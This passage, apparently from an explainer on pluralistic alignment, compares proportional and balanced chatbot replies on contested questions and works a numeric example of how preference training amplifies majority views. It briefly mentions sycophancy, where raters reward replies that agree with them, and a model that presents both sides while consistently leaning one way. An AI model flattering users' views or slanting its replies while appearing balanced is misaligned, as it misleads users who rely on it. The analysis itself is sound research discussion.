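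A proportional policy also has to be defined for a particular population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general-purpose chatbot should match, and note that many open-ended questions have no public opinion data. A survey of Americans would give different shares from a survey of all the model's users. Every standard in the opening table requires choosing a population, since welfare and majorities are also measured over some group of people, but a proportional policy makes the choice more visible.

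Perhaps the most practical objection is that users usually see only one reply, so they cannot tell a proportional policy from a biased one. Someone who asks twice may get opposite recommendations, which looks arbitrary. A developer could reduce the inconsistency by fixing the draw for each user and question, so that the shares hold across the population and each person gets a stable answer. But 55 percent of users would still get a recommendation for A with no indication that 45 percent of people disagree. A balanced reply serves users better when they ask a question once and act on the answer. Proportional draws make more sense where one reply has no room for balance. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as mainly useful for simulating populations and piloting surveys.

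### When raters prefer a balanced reply

Developers' published rules favour balance on contested topics. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, called for a fair description of the significant views when a topic has several. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones.

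Majority amplification can favor a balanced reply when one is available. Suppose the raters in the opening example also see a reply C that sets out both sides. The 55 percent value it at 0.65, slightly more than A, and the 45 percent value it at 0.6, less than B but far more than A. Everyone then prefers C to A, and C beats B by 55–45. If each pair is compared equally often, solving the fitting equations gives C a reward about 0.99 above B's and 1.52 above A's. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that gives the three replies equal probability, the optimal policy produces C more than 99.99 percent of the time.

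Training has still amplified a majority, since only 55 percent rank C first, but every reply now mentions both views. C's welfare is 0.63, below B's 0.725 but well above A's 0.33. The worse-off group gets 0.6 under C, more than it could get under any mixture of A and B. Sorensen and colleagues say, more cautiously, that RLHF may steer models towards Overton pluralism if users prefer it, and they call for more research on whether it does.

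The outcome depends on a fairly small preference for balance. If the 55 percent valued C at 0.45 instead of 0.65, they would rank it last, and B would have the highest Borda score. Raters who share a view may well prefer a reply that supports it, as the work on sycophancy suggests. Paid raters also follow instructions, so if a company tells them to reward balance, their "vote" for a balanced reply partly reflects the company's policy, and the model ends up reflecting the views of whoever wrote the guidelines as well as those of the raters.

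Balance within a reply also needs a separate check. Two replies that present both sides can differ in which view comes first, how much space each view gets and which view has the better arguments, and raters can prefer one reply for any of these reasons. At a small β, training would amplify that preference like any other, so a model could mention both sides every time and still lean the same way in nearly every reply.
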